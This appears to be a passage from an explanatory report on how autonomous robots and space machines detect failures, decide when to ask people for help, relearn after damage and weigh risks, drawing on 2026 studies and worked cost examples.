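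Some explanations remain uncertain even after an investigation. Ingenuity's first pilot, Håvard Grip, said that several scenarios fitted the data and that a lack of surface texture was the most likely. The filing on the Waymo stops does not break the total down by cause, and the company says an expert would have to review each stop to be sure that the car had needed help.

Operators also have an interest in calling a condition unforeseeable, because this is more comfortable than admitting that their tests were too narrow. ispace did admit this. Waymo called the power cut a novel challenge, while the city replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes will certainly happen and that companies should plan for them. Even when a condition was in fact new to the machine, whether it should have been is partly a judgement about the people who prepared the machine.

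Calculating a failure rate would require a record of every attempt, including the uneventful ones, and the conditions each time. For Ingenuity, this would include the terrain under all 72 flights. Researchers could then count how often the helicopter had crossed smooth sand safely before the two bad landings, which they cannot do from the investigation of a single crash.

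## Trials of failure detection, requests for help and adaptation

The ispace lander kept descending because its software used a wrong estimate of its height and ignored the sensor that could have corrected it. Engineers try to prevent such mistakes before a mission by training machines on changed environments. During the mission, they can rely on failure detectors, rules for when the machine should ask a person for help, and software that changes the machine's behaviour. The machine must detect a problem before it can ask for help or adapt.

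### Detecting failures as they happen

A failure detector compares what has happened with what should have happened. The later Monopoly agent made this comparison precisely, by calculating how much money each player should have. A robot arm cannot predict its surroundings so precisely, and whether a picture shows a failure can depend on when it was taken. A cup standing on the table is normal before the robot tries to lift it, but a sign of failure afterwards.

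Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, built a failure detector around a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after a given movement. A second network, trained on past runs labelled only as successes or failures, uses the series of predictions to give the run a failure score between 0 and 1. An alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold, which the researchers set so that no more than a chosen share of successful runs should trigger it.

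The table gives the detector's *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of failed runs that set off the alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Simulated tasks | Average length | False-alarm level | Balanced accuracy | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects on a table | 253 steps | 2% | 94% | 88% |
| Longer jobs, such as stacking six cubes | 1,484 steps | 2% | 80% | 77% |
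| Household chores | 8,557 steps | 20% | 78% | 64% |

If the actual false-alarm rates matched the chosen levels, the detector caught about 90%, 62% and 76% of the failures. It therefore missed about a quarter of the failures in the chores, even though it could interrupt one in five successful runs.

On physical arms, the detector scored a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the robot and its controller. When the researchers trained the detector on one controller's runs and used it on another's, the figure could fall to 56%, barely better than chance. They suggest that the detector had learned to treat missing an object as a failure, while the second controller sometimes recovered after a miss.

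*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports smaller tests on a physical robot. In a task with a stove, the best detector caught 8 of 11 failures. It raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts, a result compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 47%. In a task with two cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures. It missed all four failures with the first cup because those attempts ended before reaching any state the detector had learned to recognise.

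### When an alarm is worth acting on

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more work that would have succeeded. On a long mission, even rare false alarms add up. Suppose the more reliable rover from the earlier example, which makes an error on 0.1% of its 200 steps, has a detector that catches 90% of errors and wrongly stops the rover on 1% of good steps. On an average mission, the detector will catch 0.18 errors and raise two false alarms, so about 11 alarms in 12 will be false. The rover has a 13% chance of finishing without a false stop. If each stop takes a day, the false stops add 48 hours to 33 hours of work.

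Zhang and colleagues apply their false-alarm level to a whole run, which is much stricter than applying it to each step. Even so, at the 20% level, a robot would have only about an 11% chance of completing ten chores without a false alarm.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether acting on alarms was worthwhile. They saved the state of simulated robot arms throughout each run and restarted from those states more than 128,000 times to find out which failures the robots could still have avoided. They also calculated the cost of stopping and resetting the scene, assuming a reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs.

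One controller failed in about one run in seven. Stopping a failed run at its first step saved at most 0.23 of the cost of a reset, because the run would have ended at its time limit anyway. A false alarm cost up to 1.3 resets, for the reset itself and the new attempt. As there were 6.3 successful runs for each failed one, a detector that caught every failure immediately could afford to interrupt only

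0.23 / (6.3 × 1.3) = 2.8%

of the successful runs. Across both controllers and different timings of the false alarms, the limit ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%.

Real detectors had even less room for error. One that looked for a lack of progress caught 88% of the first controller's failures, but on average not until step 133 of 220. It would have been worth using if it had interrupted no more than 1% of successful runs, but it interrupted 7%. Another detector, set for a 5% false-alarm rate, interrupted 26.5%. In 15 comparisons, no detector was clearly cheaper than never intervening. Yet most had passed the usual tests of accuracy and timing, partly because every failed run lasted until the time limit, so counting steps was enough to separate failures from successes perfectly.

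The value of an alarm also depends on what the robot can do next. Only 14 of 66 failed runs had a saved state from which the controller had a good chance of succeeding by carrying on. A simple scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, put down anything it was holding and backed away, raised the number to 34. With a weaker controller, the same script reduced the number of recoverable runs.

In these simulations, a failure only wasted time. A detector is worth more if it might save the machine. Suppose each undetected error carries a 1% risk of losing a $50 million rover, and a stop costs $68,000, as in the earlier example. Catching an error then saves $432,000 on average. The rarer errors are, the lower the detector's false-alarm rate must be for it to pay for itself. If errors occur on 1% of steps, it pays for itself if it wrongly stops the rover on fewer than about 6% of steps. If errors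 occur on only 0.1% of steps, the limit is about 0.6%, so the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate is not worth using.

Detection is most useful when it triggers an easy repair. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) connected a detector to prepared recovery routines on a physical two-armed robot that packed reels. In 40 trials, the robot had 18 failures. It detected 15, recovered from 13 and completed 35 trials. If each failure happened in a different trial and would otherwise have ruined it, the robot would have completed only 22 trials without the detector.

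The detector raised no false alarms in 40 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7% per trial. The developers had also chosen the task, recorded it and written recoveries for it. The trials are good evidence that a robot can repair expected errors by itself, but they didn't test whether it can repair unexpected ones.

### Deciding when to ask

A robot that cannot fix a problem may still be able to ask for help. An influential rule for deciding when to ask comes from KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that use a language model to plan. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the method keeps every action that passes a calibrated threshold. The robot proceeds if only one action remains and asks for help if there are several.

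To set the threshold, engineers collect cases in which they know the right action and record the probability that the model gave it. If they have 99 cases and want to keep the right action 85% of the time, they sort the probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 85th as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20% and somebody tells the robot to put a cup in "the bin" when there are two. The model might give one bin a probability of 55% and the other 40%. Both are above the threshold, so the robot asks for help. If the probabilities were 90% and 8%, only one bin would be above the threshold, and the robot would go ahead.

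Calibration matters because a model's confidence is often misleading. In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) studied software that predicts what the user of an assistive device will do next. Calibration reduced the mismatch between the software's confidence and its accuracy by about a factor of ten.

The 85% guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. That resemblance is doubtful in a long task, where each action changes the next situation, and even more doubtful in an unknown environment. If a hidden condition causes the model to assign high confidence to a wrong action, only that action will pass the threshold and the robot will not ask for help.

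Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that KnowNo also assumed the robot could carry out any action it chose. Their method predicts the results of ten possible movements and adds the option "none of the above". If only that option passes, the robot asks a person to take over and later learns from the correction. In physical tests with cups and blocks, people helped during 5% to 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 16% to 26% for an older method that asks for help whenever several copies of the controller disagree.

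Other robots need far more help. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) let three simulated robot controllers request help from another program acting as an expert whenever their predicted error was too high. The researchers set the threshold using trials of whole tasks, so users could choose the success rate they wanted.

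| Controller | Success without help | Success with help | Decisions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Requests for help triggered by the threshold improved π0-FAST's success rate more than equally frequent requests made at random, which raised it only to 65.5%. Even with the threshold, π0-FAST failed more than a quarter of the time, despite requesting help on about half of its decisions. On the longest tasks, it requested help on 66% of decisions and succeeded 43% of the time.

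Asking this often is practical only if the answers come quickly. A rover that asked on 21% of its 200 steps and waited a day each time would take about six weeks to do 33 hours of work. The ground team could answer several questions at once, but not if later questions depended on the results of earlier answers.

An uncertainty threshold also ignores the danger of stopping. Suppose a vehicle under ice is low on power and has a 10% chance of being lost if it chooses its own way out, but a 40% chance if it hovers and waits for advice. A rule that lets it act only when it is 95% sure of its route would make it wait. The earlier rule for stopping would avoid this by comparing the two risks, but a threshold calibrated on a laboratory bench, where a stopped robot arm is safe, does not account for the risk of waiting.

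### Relearning after damage

Damage can make a machine's tested skills useless. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) gave simulated robots an hour to relearn their tasks after a serious fault. The faults were locked steering and drive on a rover's front right wheel, the loss of three of a spacecraft's 12 thrusters, and a 15-degree bend in the mounting of a robot arm's screwdriver.

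Robots that learn by trial and error usually need a score for each attempt. A simulator can calculate this score exactly, but a damaged rover on another planet has nobody to measure how well it is doing. The researchers therefore trained each robot's world model before the damage, over 20 million simulated steps, to predict both the effects of the robot's actions and the score they would earn. After the damage, they froze the part that predicts the score and let the robot update only the part that predicts effects. The robot then practised in its updated model, using the frozen part to score itself.

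The robots failed badly at all three jobs until they relearned, when they improved quickly but then got worse, especially the spacecraft and the screwdriver. A version that received the true scores did better, performing almost as well as a robot trained from scratch on the damaged machine. The jobs were therefore still possible after the damage, and the lack of a reliable score was a large part of the problem. The researchers think that continued learning gradually made the robot's internal picture of the world incompatible with the frozen score. A robot without a reliable score also can't easily tell when its performance has peaked and it should stop learning.

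A long mission has time for an hour of practice, which would take about four sols at Perseverance's average of 16 minutes of driving per sol. But the computing would need far more power than space-grade computers can use. The simulated robots also received accurate positions for their targets, which a real machine would have to estimate. The tests covered three kinds of damage, with three runs each, all in simulation. They show that relearning without a score can start to work, but not that operators could yet leave a damaged rover to do it alone.

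### Weighing risks on board

A robot can also adapt by changing its plans instead of relearning how to move. JPL designed EELS, a snake-like robot, for places such as the geysers of Saturn's moon Enceladus. It moves by turning screws along its body. On current missions, engineers on Earth assess the likelihood and consequences of each possible failure before they send commands. The EELS software, described in *To Boldly Go Where No Robots Have Gone Before* (Thakker, Paton and colleagues, 2024), is designed to assess these risks on board.

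In one scenario, the robot fails to detect a crater ahead, and its front segment loses contact with the ground. The software infers that the robot has become less stable and bends its body into a shape with a better grip. The robot can no longer drive in that shape, but this is much less serious than falling in, and the robot gains time to take more measurements.

For longer plans, the software looks for the best route that keeps the estimated chance of breaking a safety rule below a set limit. For example, the robot can crawl without looking by sensing its joints and the forces on them, but its position becomes less certain as it goes, so the planner works out when it should stop and raise its head to scan the terrain. The limit has to cover the whole mission because small risks on each manoeuvre add up.

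On the Athabasca Glacier in Canada, EELS made a controlled descent of 1.5 metres into a *moulin*, a shaft in the ice, while flowing water reshaped the walls. This was a demanding test of whether the robot could control its grip using only sensors in its own body. It is weaker evidence for the planner, because choosing a route is a different problem from holding on to a wall. A single short descent also gives little indication of how often such a robot would fall.

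### Testing a machine that changes itself

These remedies differ in how much they change the machine that engineers tested. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, studies three ways to improve a robot without redesigning its controller:

- detecting failures while the robot works;
- tracing successes and failures to the training examples that influenced them;
- choosing the sequence of skills most likely to succeed.

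Failure detection and better planning can work without a person and do not change the robot's tested skills. Tracing failures to training examples can fix a cause that detection only reveals, but someone has to correct the data and retrain the robot, so this method suits machines that can wait for an update. Relearning on board, as the simulated space robots did, needs no person but replaces the tested skills with new ones.

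When a machine updates itself, its earlier test results are for a different version. Suppose that a robot completes 100 tasks a day without failing and updates itself every night. After 30 days it has 3,000 successes, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. But each version has done only 100 tasks, so the bound for each is 3%. The older results are still relevant if the updates are small, but someone has to show that they are.

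Even a small change to a robot can invalidate its safety threshold. Liu and colleagues let their robots store the expert's corrections and consult them later, without altering the neural network. The robots succeeded more often and asked for help less often, but the old threshold no longer guaranteed the chosen success rate. The researchers had to run more trials and reset the threshold after each update. This is quick in a simulator, but a robot on another world would have to find safe tasks to test itself on.

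Space engineers have good reasons to be cautious about systems that adapt. They currently design a feasible mission with minimal risk, make the hardware robust and then test it, according to the outline of a talk by JPL's Issa Nesnas. The talk was part of *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving*, a Keck Institute for Space Studies event at Caltech in October 2026. The organisers wanted to identify where testing and checks from Earth fail for adaptive systems. They also called for a principled way to check algorithms that alter a system's own models, and said there were few experts on the subject.

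Checking those algorithms would mean counting each adaptation as one trial, like each new building in the earlier example. The simulated space robots provide only nine trials, and in all three jobs their performance improved at first and then declined.

Another option is to keep a separate, tested layer of software fixed while the learned part changes. Workshop notes from the Computing Research Association, CRA (2020), suggest that such a layer could keep a system's behaviour within safe bounds where engineers cannot verify that the system is safe enough. This works well for a rule such as a maximum slope, but less well when the rule itself has become wrong, as on the featureless stretch of the crater rim, where engineers had to relax Perseverance's usual protection to get the rover across.

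There is also a case for accepting machines that adapt. Thakker and colleagues argue that a robot on Enceladus might never move if it followed the cautious rules of Mars missions. They add that stopping to wait for help from Earth may not be enough where the surroundings change quickly. Amini and colleagues recommend new ways to get autonomous software onto missions, but the successful flight demonstrations they cite mostly support software that engineers tested before launch, not software that rewrites itself.

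The case for accepting an update is much stronger when a machine is damaged, because its earlier test results no longer apply. Suppose a healthy rover has an 82% chance of finishing its mission. An update would raise this to 90% if it worked, but has a 20% chance of disabling the rover, so accepting it would lower the overall chance to 72%. If damage had cut the rover's chance to 5%, and an equally risky update could restore it to 40%, accepting would raise the overall chance to 32%. If the rover can wait safely, its team can first try the update on a copy on Earth. A vehicle trapped under ice would have to risk the update without this help.
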